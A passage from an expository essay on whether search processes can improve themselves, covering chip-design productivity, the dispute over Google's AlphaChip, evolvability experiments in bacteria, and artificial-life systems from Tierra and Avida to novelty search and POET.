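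A commentary on the study, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was at the start, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it is unsurprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" On every measure they use, it is getting harder to achieve for chips.

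Their data end in 2014. By 2020, Mirhoseini and colleagues were citing the end of Moore's law as a reason to build specialised chips.

### A series of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing exponentially after silicon chips reach their limits. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he measures how many calculations per second $1,000 can buy, and traces the figure back to about 1900. It rose through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one approached its limits, another took over. Kurzweil argues that a slowdown in one technology creates pressure to find its successor. Moore's law describes only the fifth technology, and he expects three-dimensional circuits to come next.

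Kurzweil and his critics generally agree that individual technologies follow S-curves, or logistic curves, and eventually level off. They disagree about whether new S-curves will keep arriving on time. Suppose each technology improves computing 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings. If a successor takes over every 20 years, the long-run doubling time is two years. If the next two successors take 40 and 80 years to arrive, the doubling time rises to four years and then eight.

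Pressure to find a successor doesn't guarantee that one exists. Airlines would have liked faster aircraft, but most airliners still fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s. Kurzweil's five technologies also give only four transitions, and he picked them knowing which had succeeded.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues partly support Kurzweil, because the semiconductor industry responded to harder problems with more research. But if research effort has to grow by 6.8% a year while the skilled workforce grows by 1%, the industry's share of that workforce doubles every 12 years, which can't go on indefinitely. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on either finding technologies that are easier to improve than silicon chips or having something other than people do more of the research.

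The design programs described so far can't supply the new technologies. A placement program only moves the components on its netlist, so no amount of computing would have led it from vacuum tubes to transistors. But such programs might reduce the number of people needed for each design, and Google's researchers set out to do this with machine learning.

### AlphaChip

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip at Google to place a chip's large components, called macros, many of which are blocks of memory. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely.

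AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the program rules out squares that would be too crowded, and a neural network chooses from the rest. A simpler method then positions the millions of small gates, grouped into a few thousand clusters, as if springs connected them. AlphaChip calculates a score from the estimated wire length and congestion, uses it to adjust the network, and starts again with an empty chip.

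There are far too many layouts to try them all. On a 30-by-30 grid, 133 macros can be arranged in about 10^393 ways, including arrangements in which macros overlap. AlphaChip needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts, and commercial software can take more than a day to evaluate one, so AlphaChip trains on a quick approximate score called the proxy cost.

Annealing starts from scratch on each chip, but AlphaChip can train on earlier blocks and keep what it learns in its network. This pre-training is a limited form of self-redesign because it changes how the program produces new layouts. It can't change the proxy cost, the grid or the order in which macros are placed, all of which people chose.

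Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs AI models. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU version, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, called Trillium, and report that AlphaChip's advantage over human experts grew with each version. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

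This is the closest thing to evidence that the program's gains accumulate. But it covers only three generations and comes from the developers, who may have improved the program themselves in the meantime.

Critics dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older software. Markov objects that the 2021 *Nature* paper gave results for only five blocks, all secret, and that the six-hour figure excludes pre-training. He also considers placing macros one by one a handicap, since annealing can move a macro again later. He cites two studies in which annealing did better, one by a different team at Google and one from the University of California, San Diego.

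Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego team didn't test the method properly. They say the team left out pre-training, used 26 processes to collect practice layouts where Google had used 512, stopped training too early, and chose chip designs for outdated manufacturing technology. In one of Google's own tests, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also report a blind comparison in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders can't check these results because the vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail.

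The San Diego team then repeated the tests with most of these objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used the pre-trained network that Google had released, ten times as many collecting processes as before, twice the recommended amount of training, and designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. Their largest test of this kind joined four copies of an open-source processor core, with 532 macros in all:

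| Method | Wire length (metres) | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 3.89 | 0.707 | 189 |
| Simulated annealing | 3.42 | 0.693 | 10 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 3.05 | 0.992 | 0.08 |
| Human expert | 3.83 | 1.233 | not given |

Annealing produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's and needed no graphics processors, while AlphaChip used eight. The team's equipment trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's, which explains only part of the difference in time. However, AlphaChip narrowly beat annealing on proxy cost for one 12-nanometre design, by 0.943 to 0.956.

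Pre-training on earlier designs didn't noticeably shorten the time to a good layout on three versions of a smaller block. On the block with 532 macros, however, AlphaChip failed to converge on a solution without it. Pre-training can evidently help, but less consistently than Google had reported.

The table also shows a problem with the evaluator. Cadence's program had the shortest wires but a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with low proxy costs and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by wire length, power and timing on the finished chip. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing. Beyond a certain point, lowering the proxy cost doesn't necessarily improve the chip.

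Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Markov co-wrote one of the studies he cites and, according to Goldie and colleagues, held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng helped create one of the older placement programs in the comparison. A former Google researcher alleged fraud in a lawsuit over his dismissal. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. *Nature* investigated, removed a warning it had attached to the paper, and published an addendum in 2024.

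As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. Patrick Madden, a critic, has pointed out in Communications of the ACM that Google could settle much of the argument by publishing its own results on public test designs. AlphaChip may well be useful on Google's chips, where it has trained on similar blocks, but there is no good public evidence yet that it searches better than well-written older software. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats human layouts as the standard, and recommends using experts' designs to learn how layouts should be scored.

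Meanwhile, the San Diego team improved annealing by combining it with a 1994 technique for concentrating effort on the most promising of several parallel runs. This and better use of multiple processors lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% in the same time with a quarter of the computing resources.

### Companies trying to close the loop

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of the process. At its launch, the company announced that AI models would design the next generation of chips, which would then be used to train more advanced models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). It says it will speed up every stage of chip design. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article on the Swedish electronics site etn.se, describes a narrower role for the company's software, which takes over after engineers have specified the chip, designed its architecture, and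 written and verified the code.

Investors soon valued Ricursive at $4 billion. In January 2026 it had no commercial chip and no public test results, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the founders said in October that their software optimises a whole chip at once instead of block by block. It produces wavy layouts that engineers would not normally draw, but they left the details for later. Goldie also spoke of what would become possible if a chip took a week to design, which is still a goal.

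Established vendors are automating the earlier steps too. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an AI agent for chip design and verification that Cadence announced in February 2026, and a similar product from Siemens. Language models may be able to take over some of the coding that narrow programs never could. AlphaEvolve, a Google program that uses language models to edit code, has already done this for a small circuit in a TPU.

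AlphaChip's six hours cover only the placement of macros in one block, though some press reports say it cut chip development from years to hours. If a chip took two years to design and placement accounted for eight weeks of that, making placement instantaneous would shorten the design time by less than 8%. Even if the whole design took a week, a factory would still need months to make the first chips.

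Goldie expects demand for computing to rise at least 10,000-fold within five years. Moore's law at its historical pace would make chips less than six times as dense in that time. Most of the rest would have to come from better architectures, more efficient software and many more chips. Faster design does little to speed up building the factories that make chips.

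## Living organisms whose way of varying also evolves

Chip design relies on people to set its goals and write its tests, but natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains without anyone doing either. Organisms vary, those whose variations help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the variations. Evolution in the wild therefore meets the strong reading of "without general intelligence".

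Yudkowsky holds that evolution has hardly changed its methods. Biologists who disagree study evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. According to Crother and Murray's *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (2019), the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson used the word in 1931 to mean simply the ability of living things to evolve. Later writers used it to mean how well something evolves, which raises the question of whether evolution can improve its own search procedure. In *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), Watson, Mills and colleagues argue that variation, selection and inheritance are all partly products of earlier evolution.

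### Ways of varying that organisms inherit

A mutation is a change in DNA, often an error made in copying it. A cell's proteins correct most copying errors, but genes carry the instructions for these proteins, so a mutation can damage the repair system. The cell's descendants then inherit a higher mutation rate. Biologists call such strains mutators.

Suppose a particular useful mutation occurs once in 100 million cell divisions. A million cells that each divide once an hour will produce it after 100 hours on average, while a million mutators, cells that mutate at 100 times the usual rate, will produce it after one hour. But mutators also accumulate harmful mutations faster, and *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) notes that most mutations are neutral or slightly harmful.

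Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Deepa Agashe's team altered the DNA-copying machinery of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to change which kinds of mutation were common. Strains biased towards normally rare kinds had more beneficial mutations available. In strains that exaggerated the usual bias, the supply fell by up to a factor of ten. A lineage can evidently run short of improvements from its usual kinds of mutation while other kinds could still produce them.

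Sex recombines existing variations. If two useful mutations arise in different bacteria that reproduce only by dividing, their descendants compete and the population may lose one of the mutations. Sexual reproduction can put both into one offspring. Bacteria can also take up pieces of DNA from other cells, sometimes from other species. *Distinguishing among evolutionary and ecological processes shaping microbiome dynamics* suggests that the sources of their variation may resemble those of sexual organisms more than biologists often assume.

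Sexual recombination is narrower than recombination in technology. Sex mostly exchanges versions of the same genes within a species, whereas engineers can take a turbine developed for aircraft and put it in a power station. Sex breaks up good combinations as well as making them.

Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, which leaves one copy to do the old job while the other is free to change. Li and colleagues selected for a new colour in *E. coli* that carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently reach the new colour faster. Often one copy stopped working before it could become useful.

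Development, the process by which a fertilised egg grows into a body, also affects which mutations are useful. A longer neck needs longer bones, muscles, blood vessels and nerves. If each needed its own mutation, with a chance of one in 1,000, all four would occur in one birth in a trillion. But muscles, vessels and nerves largely grow to fit the bones around them, so one mutation that affects bone growth can lengthen the whole neck. Development is modular when a group of parts can change together like this without disturbing the rest of the body. The genes that control development also evolve, so past evolution affects which changes later mutations can make.

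Other parts of the search procedure are nearly fixed. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* notes that the genetic code, which matches DNA letters to the building blocks of proteins, arose early in the history of life and no longer changes substantially. Yudkowsky is right about this part, because changing the code now would alter a large share of a cell's proteins at once.

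### Can selection favour a future benefit?

None of these mechanisms shows that selection made organisms good at evolving. Natural selection acts on present differences in survival and reproduction. A gene that would help descendants adapt to an ice age gives no advantage to animals that live before it. If the gene uses extra energy, selection removes it, and even if it is harmless, a population can lose it by chance before the ice age begins.

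Watson and colleagues add that evolved changes in development seem as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it, unless something also selects for long-term success. There is also a problem of definition, because if evolution only finds forms of development that suited past environments, that looks like ordinary adaptation and not the evolution of evolvability. They propose a solution based on models of learning, in which many small adjustments to the connections between simple parts can make a whole system respond better. They argue that natural selection can adjust the relationships between genes in an equivalent way.

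The way organisms vary could also evolve more directly, in two ways. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a useful mutation it caused, because a dividing bacterium passes on both. Biologists call this second-order selection. Selection can also act on whole lineages, if slow-adapting lineages die out and faster-adapting ones replace them. Sceptics doubt that selection among lineages is strong enough to matter, since individuals live and die far more often than lineages do.

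Evidence was scarce for a long time. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in a long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. Evolvability can therefore help a strain win, but the result doesn't show that selection built it up step by step. Wagner (2022) reviewed the question and still found little relevant experimental evidence.

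### Bacteria that evolved a switch

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) directly tested selection among lineages in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that has two forms in a still vial of broth. One form makes large amounts of cellulose and builds a mat at the surface. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants with the other form. Mats give non-producers something to colonise, and non-producers use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mutants that can live at the surface.

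The researchers started a vial with mat-builders, waited six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for a colony of non-producers. They used one to start a new vial, waited three days and looked for mat-builders. Every vial began with a single form, so the bacteria had to produce the other by a new mutation each time. If the other form did not appear, the researchers declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages over three years.

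In two groups, mutations disabled a gene for DNA repair and raised the mutation rate across the genome, 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. A third group died out at the 48th switch. In the fourth, the overall mutation rate did not change, but one place in the genome began to mutate extremely often.

The team traced 548 mutations across 84 genes in that fourth group. Many of the mutations were dead ends because they had damaged a gene beyond repair. Over time, most switches came to depend on one gene, *pflu0185*. Its protein breaks down a molecule that turns on cellulose production, so the bacteria build mats when the gene is disabled and stop producing cellulose when it is restored.

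Most of the switches in this gene added or removed copies of a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC. The two strands of DNA occasionally separate and rejoin out of line, and the next copy of the gene then gains or loses a repeat. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters shift the grouping of everything that follows, and the protein stops working. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, because 21 extra letters make seven groups of three.

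| Stage of the surviving line | Copies of GGTGCCC | Rate of such shifts (ancestor = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 1 |
| Last common ancestor of the survivors | 1 | 3 |
| After the first duplication | 2 | about 450 |
| Most copies in the main experiment | 6 | more than 10,000 |

Extra copies raise the rate because they give the strands more ways to rejoin out of line. The rate first rose threefold, before any duplication. Some earlier mutations had weakened the protein, and others had compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Frequent transcription makes DNA more likely to mutate.

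Each of these mutations spread because it produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. This weakens the usual objection to selection for evolvability, which assumes that the mutations involved bring no immediate benefit. The mutations also differed in how they affected later switches, and selection among lineages acted on those differences. Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had switched in other ways. Once switches through the repeat became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

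The mutation rate did not keep rising, even though more copies make further copying errors more likely. Every lineage that gained copies fell back to a single one from time to time. The researchers then started 32 lineages from a two-copy strain, with a thirtieth of the earlier population and only 24 hours per switch. All the lineages that made their first switch by losing the extra copy died at the next one. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average and up to 16. The mutation rate rose when the test became harder, which suggests that it had stopped rising earlier because the bacteria were already switching fast enough.

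The repeat also helped the bacteria adapt in other ways. In the six-day phase, 21% of switches that used it came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these mutations were useful, and one raised the fitness of the mat-building form by about 30%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to acquire other adaptations.

Selection among lineages can therefore build a mechanism that makes useful mutations more likely. It is less clear how often this happens in nature. Barnett and colleagues call their experimental regime contrived because they strictly enforced extinction and replacement. Even then, the mutable repeat took over in only one of four groups. They argue that disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions because the immune system repeatedly forces them to change, and such bacteria do carry many mutable repeats.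 People chose the two target forms in the experiment but designed none of the mutations.

The repeat helped the bacteria make a switch that their ancestors had already made dozens of times, so it was closer to a memory than to foresight. *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, nevertheless describes organisms as able to "anticipate" environmental change. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, by Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), reports experiments with self-replicating computer programs in which biased mutations helped in familiar environments and higher mutation rates helped in new ones.

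### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

Lenski's long-term evolution experiment keeps the environment constant. Since 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor have lived in flasks with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows back in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive old bacteria and let them compete with their descendants.

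Fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates in such a contest. At w = 1.5, the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice. Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One is a power law,

w = (1 + bt)^a, with b = 0.00515 and a = 0.0950

where t is the number of generations. It rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. The other, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), approaches a ceiling of about 1.70. (Biologists call this second curve hyperbolic, but it is unrelated to hyperbolic growth.)

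| Generation | Fitness, power law | Fitness, curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1 million | 2.25 | 1.70 |

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new contests with nine of the populations for *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (2015). Mean fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%. Over the last 10,000 generations, which were not in the data used to fit either curve, fitness rose by 2.7%, compared with predictions of 1.7% and 0.5% respectively.

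Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the first 50,000 generations. The power law fitted slightly better than the curve with a ceiling on two measures of fitness. On the original measure, it explained 70.1% of the variation, compared with 68.2%. The power law's better predictions are stronger evidence for it than its better fit. Even so, data from 60,000 generations can't rule out a ceiling far above the fitness reached so far.

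A missing ceiling does not mean runaway growth. Differentiating the power law gives

dw/dt = ab × w^(1 − 1/a)

This is the growth rule from the first section with p = 1 − 1/0.095, or about −9.5. Because the exponent is negative, each gain slows the next ones. When fitness rises by 10%, the rate of gain falls by about 60%. If the curve continued to hold, fitness would take about 286,000 generations to double, or roughly 120 years in the laboratory. The next doubling would take about 420 million generations, or 175,000 years.

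The exponent cannot be compared directly with the 0.8 estimated for chips, because fitness is a ratio of growth rates and small differences in it compound. After 100 generations, a strain with a 5% advantage outnumbers a rival that started with the same population by 32 to 1. But the number of descendants after a fixed time does not grow exponentially from generation to generation either, because that would require fitness to rise by a constant amount per generation, and the increments are shrinking.

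Wiser's team explained the slowdown with a model in which useful mutations help less as the bacteria become fitter, and lineages with different useful mutations compete instead of combining them. Sex would reduce this competition, but mutations would still help less as fitness rose. Wiser (2015) found the same type of curve in Avida, a digital world of self-replicating programs.

Some of the populations became mutators, which changed their own search procedure. They gained fitness faster, as the model had predicted, but still showed no runaway growth. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three populations that had become mutators early gained an average of 5.9% in fitness, and the other six gained 4.7%. With so few populations, the difference may be partly due to chance.

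Fitness figures can also miss the appearance of a new ability. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use. This was the experiment's most novel result, but the standard fitness test no longer worked on that population, so it was not among the nine populations.

Lenski's flasks also keep the environment fixed. In nature, other organisms make up much of a species' environment, so when predators, prey or parasites evolve, they change which variations survive. The evaluator therefore evolves too, but Watson and colleagues see no general reason why these changes should benefit the species or its ecosystem.

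### The major transitions

On a few occasions, evolution has also changed what it copies and selects. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these changes the major transitions. Separate replicating molecules became linked in chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, cells formed organisms, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. After such a transition, units that once reproduced independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole". (One later proposal adds artificial intelligence to the list.)

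When genes are separate, one that copies itself quickly can crowd out a slower one even if the cell needs both. If the genes share a chromosome, the cell copies them together, so each gene's success depends on how well the whole set works. Similarly, when a body grows from a single cell, its cells have nearly identical genes, so selection among them has little to act on, and most of the heritable differences are between bodies.

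This is a deeper form of self-redesign than a higher mutation rate, because it creates a new kind of individual that can vary and compete. It is also hard to achieve, because the new groups must vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. In a thesis on the evolution of multicellularity, Summers (2023) points out that groups do not automatically have these abilities just because their cells do. Selection cannot favour good groups until groups can reproduce. According to Watson and colleagues, biologists still disagree about whether the transitions have a common cause or are independent accidents.

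The dates of these transitions can look like acceleration, but three gaps are too few to distinguish an accelerating process from irregular jumps. Cells are at least 3.5 billion years old, complex cells perhaps 2 billion, animals more than 600 million, and insect colonies with sterile workers roughly 150 million, so the gaps are about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.45 billion years. But multicellular life evolved many times, and some red algae had many cells more than a billion years ago. If red algae represent the transition to multicellular life instead of animals, the last two gaps are both about 0.9 billion years. The dates are also uncertain by up to hundreds of millions of years, and biologists chose the list with hindsight.

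It is also unclear whether a transition should speed up evolution. Large organisms usually have smaller populations and longer generations than bacteria. In Lenski's laboratory, *E. coli* goes through 60,000 generations in about 25 years. People, at 25 years per generation, would need 1.5 million years. Multicellular life gained bodies with specialised tissues, but selection tests far fewer of its variants in a given time.

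## Evolution in artificial worlds, from Tierra to POET

Even fast-growing bacteria need many minutes to divide, but a small computer program can copy itself in a fraction of a second. Researchers in artificial life, which builds lifelike systems in software, have therefore started evolution in simulated worlds to see whether it keeps producing new kinds of things. They write the rules and then mostly don't intervene, so these worlds fall between the weak and strong readings of "without general intelligence".

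### Von Neumann's machine and its description

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine was his answer to a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Yet complex organisms descend from simple ones. His solution, in lectures that appeared after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), combines three devices with a description on a tape:

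- The constructor, A, builds any machine X from its description, φ(X).
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order.

Given φ(X), the controller has the copier make two copies of it. The controller then has the constructor build X from one copy, which is used up in the process, and attaches the other to X. If X is A + B + C, the machine has reproduced itself, along with the description its offspring will need. Because the machine both copies the description and builds from it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

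Suppose the description also covers an extra device, D. The parent, A + B + C, then builds A + B + C + D, which passes D on to its own offspring. The constructor can follow any description, so a more complex machine needs a longer tape but no new machinery for reproduction. A random change in the part of the tape that describes D produces a modified device, D′, which later generations inherit. A change in the part that describes A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile, so evolution can alter what these machines do much more easily than how they reproduce.

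Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can only make simpler machines, while above that size the process can become "explosive", with each machine making more capable ones. He guessed that the minimum size was in the millions of parts, but added that it depends on what counts as a part. His argument proves that complexity can grow, but not that random changes will find useful devices. He left open whether the machines would become more efficient, partly because he had no clear definition of efficiency.

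His detailed design needs about 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines. Nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995. The mathematician Nils Barricelli began with a much simpler design, a strip of squares containing whole numbers. At each step, the number 3 copied itself three squares to the right, and −3 copied itself three squares to the left. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

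He then changed the rules so that each number needed another number nearby to reproduce. In experiments from 1953 on a computer at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, groups of cooperating numbers formed, repaired damage and acquired parasites. Later he made groups play a simple board game for contested squares. The groups got better at the game in several runs, but in at least one a parasite disrupted the improvement.

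### Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), is a world of short programs that share a memory of 60,000 instructions. Random changes ruin most software, so Ray designed a language to tolerate them better. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. An ordinary program might jump to memory location 4,712, and changing one digit would send it somewhere useless. A Tierra program instead jumps to the nearest matching marker, a short pattern of do-nothing instructions, so it can still work after moving or changing length.

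Ray wrote the first program, which is 80 instructions long. It measures its own length, reserves a block of free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy. Tierra adds occasional copying errors and random changes to memory. Programs take turns on the processor, and when memory fills up, a routine Ray called the reaper removes programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Ray set no goal for the programs, and they became common if they left many copies before the reaper removed them.

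Programs could read and run one another's code but not overwrite it. Parasites that relied on this soon appeared. A typical one had 45 instructions and no copying routine. To copy itself, it jumped to the matching marker in a neighbour and ran the neighbour's routine. Parasites reproduced quickly because they were short, but they couldn't reproduce where hosts were rare. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that took control when a parasite ran their code and made the parasite copy them instead.

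Evolution also shortened the programs. One self-sufficient program had 22 instructions and copied itself nearly six times as fast as the original. The copying routine is part of each program, so evolution in Tierra can change it, for example so that it copies several instructions on each pass through the loop.

The interesting changes came early, however, and later runs brought mostly small adjustments and variations on the same few survival strategies. Programs competed only for processor time and memory, so short, fast ones usually beat elaborate ones. In the later 1990s, Ray ran a version across networked computers and started it with programs made of two types of cell. He hoped that a richer environment would favour more cell types, but the number of types did not grow.

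### Avida and the value of easier tasks

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown built Avida in 1993. Each program in Avida has its own memory and receives extra processor time if it performs useful calculations as well as reproducing. People choose which calculations are rewarded, so they write part of the evaluator.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how evolution produces an ability that needs many parts. Their hardest task was EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they match. The programs' only logical operation is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so a program must combine several NANDs to compute EQU. The shortest program the researchers knew of that computed EQU had 19 instructions.

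They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Programs ran faster if they performed EQU or any of eight easier functions. The simplest doubled a program's processing speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of another 50.

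No particular intermediate step was essential. The researchers also removed the reward for each easier function in turn, then for each pair, and EQU still evolved in at least one population in every case. Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits similarly depended on intermediate goals.

One line of descent reached EQU in 111 steps, 18 of which were harmful when they occurred. The step just before EQU was very harmful because it destroyed the program's ability to perform a simpler function. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that computed EQU, the program could no longer compute it. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed this route.

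The experiment shows that blind variation can build a complicated ability if simpler abilities are useful along the way. But the researchers had listed all nine functions beforehand, so it doesn't show that the process is open-ended. Once a program can perform them all, it can improve only in efficiency.

### How to tell whether evolution is open-ended

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and Emile Snyder proposed a test based on "evolutionary activity statistics". Researchers count how long a component, such as a gene, lasts. A gene that appears at step 100 and still exists at step 600 has an activity of 500. Some useless genes last a long time by luck, so researchers also run a neutral model with similar births, deaths and mutations but random survival. They count a new gene as significant only if it lasts longer than luck would usually allow.

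The team called evolution unbounded if significant new components kept appearing while either the number of components or their average activity kept growing. By this test, the fossil record of animal families showed unbounded evolution, but the artificial worlds they examined did not.

In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his world of competing creatures with evolving neural networks, passed the test. Few thought Geb had matched life, so critics took this as a reason to look for better tests. Activity measures how long components last, not how complex or different they are, and the result depends on which components the researchers choose. In 2019, Emily Dolson and colleagues proposed looking only at lineages that persist. They also proposed measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately, so that a world could pass on novelty but fail on complexity.

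Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) defined open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The system is open-ended if its products keep becoming harder to predict from any fixed stretch of its past, yet studying more of its past makes them easier to predict. Random static doesn't qualify, because studying it longer doesn't help the observer predict it. Neither does a process that only refines one design, since it eventually stops producing surprises. Whether a system qualifies can depend on the observer, and a finite record can't show that the surprises will continue.

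Critics who doubt that any artificial world has matched life often point to the major transitions, in which new kinds of individual evolved. Programs have cooperated and formed groups, but no artificial world has repeatedly produced larger individuals out of smaller ones without designers building in the next level. The worlds may be too small, since each of Avida's populations had 3,600 programs, while Earth has something like 10^30 bacteria. But a larger memory alone would probably not have fixed this in Tierra, where novelty became rare long before the generations ran out.

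### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley suspected that rewarding progress towards a goal was part of the trouble. If robots in a maze are scored by how close they get to the exit, and only a wall separates the exit from a dead end, selection favours robots that drive into the dead end over those that start along the correct, roundabout path.

Their novelty search, which they set out fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), ignores the goal and rewards robots for doing something new:

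1. A neural network steers each robot through the maze for a fixed time.
2. The program records the robot's behaviour, here just the point where it stopped.
3. It finds the 15 most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones.
4. The robot's novelty score is its average distance from those 15 stopping points.
5. Robots with high scores become parents of the next generation, and sufficiently novel behaviours enter the archive.

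Suppose the score used three neighbours instead of 15, and a robot stopped 3, 4 and 8 units from the nearest earlier stopping points. Its score would be the average distance, 5, whether or not it was near the exit. As the archive fills up, stopping points that are easy to reach score lower, and the remaining novel ones tend to require better steering.

On a difficult maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit succeeded in three. The maze's outer wall helped novelty search by limiting where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall, novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, because robots could always score by wandering to new places outside.

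Novelty search changes how robots are evaluated, but people still define what counts as different. In the maze, difference is measured by where a robot stops, so one that reaches the same point by a much cleverer route gets no credit. The maze, the robot's body, the distance formula and the possible mutations also stay fixed. The search's archive keeps raising the standard for novelty, but an enclosed maze has a limited number of distinguishable stopping points, so the search eventually runs out of new ones.

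### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), by Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley, adds new problems as the old ones become easy. POET's solvers are neural networks that control a two-legged walker in a flat, side-on world. Its problems are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. A run begins with an untrained network on an almost flat course, and then repeats this cycle:

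1. POET takes courses whose walkers do well and changes them at random, for example by widening the gaps.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers.
3. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from earlier ones and keeps the most novel. Once there are 20 active courses, the oldest make room for new ones.
4. Each network improves on its own course through many small random changes to its connections, with more weight on changes that raise its score.
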